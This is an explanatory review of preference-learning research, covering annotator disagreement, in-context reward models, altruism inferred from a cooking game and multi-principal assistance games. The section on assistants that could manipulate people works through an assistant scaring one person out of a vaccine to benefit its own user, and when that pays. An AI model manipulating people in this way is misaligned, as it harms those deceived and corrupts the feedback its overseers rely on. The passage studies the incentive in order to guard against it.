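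A 50–50 split can also mean that nobody has a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats "neither" as a possible response, which a forced choice records as a preference for one side. It considers asking the same annotator again and letting annotators abstain. If people are indifferent and choose at random, they will answer repeated questions inconsistently, whereas people with firm opposing preferences will repeat their answers. But a stable answer doesn't necessarily express a value, and the paper cautions that not every persistent disagreement deserves to count as legitimate pluralism.

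In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, instead of relying on a fixed list of types. The transformer predicts a new person's choices from a few examples, without being retrained for each person. They prove that a simple one-layer transformer given only choices can fail on some new people even with unlimited examples. This is because it applies a fixed linear rule to the average of a person's choices, but the person's reward weights are not a linear function of that average.

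This limit comes from the simplified network in Sun and colleagues' proof, although they describe it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. If a person makes logit choices and the examples are varied enough, an unlimited number of choices would determine the log-odds for every comparison, and therefore the weights.

Response times help in practice, though. The table shows how often GPT-2, a small language model, correctly predicted choices by people unlike those in its training data.

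| Test | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 69% | 88% |
| Food choices, 4 examples | 58% | 61% |
| Food choices, 16 examples | 63% | 71% |

The food data came from 42 participants. Sun and colleagues wanted their method to adapt to individuals, but they grouped a few participants together and treated them as one new type. They therefore still assumed a shared reward within that group, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would adapt to one person.

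### Learning altruism from a cooking game

People also reveal values in how they treat each other. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Rao and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how altruistic two groups of people were from their play in a version of Overcooked. Participants made and delivered onion soup, and could see another cook whose kitchen required more walking. This cook, secretly a bot, asked for help, and participants could give it onions but then delivered less soup themselves.

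The study recruited 190 adults who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino. The Latino group helped more on average, and an AI agent that learned from their play gave away more onions than one that learned from the white group's play. Oliveira and colleagues then had the agents decide whether to donate money to someone in need, and the agent trained on the Latino group was again more generous.

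The second test shows that the learned reward carries over to a new situation, but not that the participants' own values do. Showing that would require watching the participants make the second decision. Some participants may also have given onions because they expected the other cook to return the favour or cared less about delivering soup, rather than out of altruism. Varying the partners, as in the test of the altruism model on simulated chefs, would help separate these explanations.

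Even a correct group average is weak evidence about any one member. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another always help, and everyone else never does. If we pick one person at random from each group, there is a 64% chance that the person from the more generous group is no more generous than the other. An assistant that used ethnicity to estimate a person's altruism would therefore often be wrong, and it would be stereotyping people. The group average is better used as a starting point that a person's own choices can quickly override, as in partial pooling.

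### Assistants that could manipulate people

An assistant that learns from people's choices may be able to change those choices. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, study settings where each person has an assistant that must learn what that person wants. An assistant may gain by manipulating another person, because that person's behaviour affects everyone, as does what their own assistant learns from it.

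The proposed solution, the Shared Value Prior, has each assistant assume that people's rewards are similar. The assistant can then learn about its own person's reward from other people's choices. This gives it a reason to observe those choices without interfering, since interference would destroy the information.

For example, suppose Gus's assistant doesn't know whether he would value a vaccine's protection more than he would dislike its side effects. Being vaccinated is worth either 1 or −1 to him, with equal probability. Hana is about to make the same decision for herself. The assistant could scare her into declining, which would get Gus an earlier appointment worth 0.2, or it could wait and copy her choice.

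If the assistant manipulates Hana and has Gus vaccinated, Gus gets 0.2 on average. If it waits, and Hana's tastes match his with probability s, he gets (2s − 1)/2. With s = 0.9 this is 0.4, so the assistant does better to leave Hana alone. With s = 0.5 her choice gives no information about Gus's tastes, and the assistant does better to manipulate her. It switches from manipulating to waiting when s rises above 0.7.

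The argument depends on manipulation making Hana's choice uninformative. Ward supports this with a theorem that a person's reward becomes unidentifiable if others can manipulate the person arbitrarily. If the assistant can make Hana decline regardless of what she wants, her declining is equally likely under every possible reward, so observing it, however often, doesn't change the assistant's beliefs. But some manipulation leaves choices informative. If the assistant knew that its story lowered Hana's gain from the vaccine by exactly 2, it could correct for this, just as an observer can correct for a fine of known size. An assistant that can influence people in small, predictable ways might therefore learn from them while manipulating them.

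The protection also fades as the assistant learns. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Gus wants the vaccine. Even if Hana declined, it would think there was a 68% chance that he wanted it, so it would have him vaccinated whatever she did. Watching her choice is then of no use to the assistant, but scaring her still earns Gus 0.2. This objection is weaker if people's values keep changing or new decisions keep arising, because the assistant always has something left to learn.

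The prior also does less to discourage manipulation in a large population. An assistant that can watch a thousand people loses almost no information by manipulating one of them, since it can still learn from the other 999. If it can gain by manipulating many people, it only needs to leave enough of them alone to learn from.

Finally, people's rewards may not be similar. A false belief that they are can still protect Hana, because the assistant's incentives depend on what it believes. If the assistant believes s = 0.9 but the truth is 0.5, it will wait and copy her, although this doesn't benefit Gus on average. As with pooling data, the assumption helps Gus only if people differ little compared with the assistant's uncertainty about him. If the assistant can discover that s is really 0.5, it will lose its reason not to manipulate Hana. Designers could keep the assistant from learning this,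 but it would then keep misjudging people whose values are unusual. A direct rule against manipulation would work whether or not people agree, but designers would have to define manipulation, which they don't have to do if they rely on the prior.

### One assistant for several people

When one assistant serves several people, those people may try to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards but has to learn those rewards from their actions. Voting theory suggests that this will be difficult. An and Du explain that any deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly in some situation, unless one voter dictates the result.

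Fickinger and colleagues avoid this obstacle by having people act before the robot does and keep the reward they collect, so people lose some reward if they pretend to have different preferences. The researchers prove that if people obtain a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, each person does best by acting on their true preferences, whatever the others do.

Suppose one of the annotators who dishonestly ranked C above B values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. If the lie makes a robot choose A instead of B in ten later rounds, the annotator gains 0.2 × 10 = 2. A survey has no penalty for lying, so the annotator comes out ahead. If the annotator received C instead of B each time they claimed to prefer it, they would lose 0.8 per lie. Three lies would lose them 2.4, which is more than they could gain.

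This remedy works best when people do much of the work themselves, but people often want an assistant so that they don't have to. It also weakens as the robot's later decisions matter more. In the example, if the robot acted for 100 rounds, the annotator would gain 20 by lying, and honesty would be worthwhile only if the annotator had to bear the losses from 26 lies.

The robot also can't learn from honest choices how to compare one person's reward with another's, which it needs to do to maximise their sum. And if people's rewards depend on each other's actions, the robot can misread even honest behaviour. For example, the helper wrongly concluded that two selfish players liked mutual defection best.
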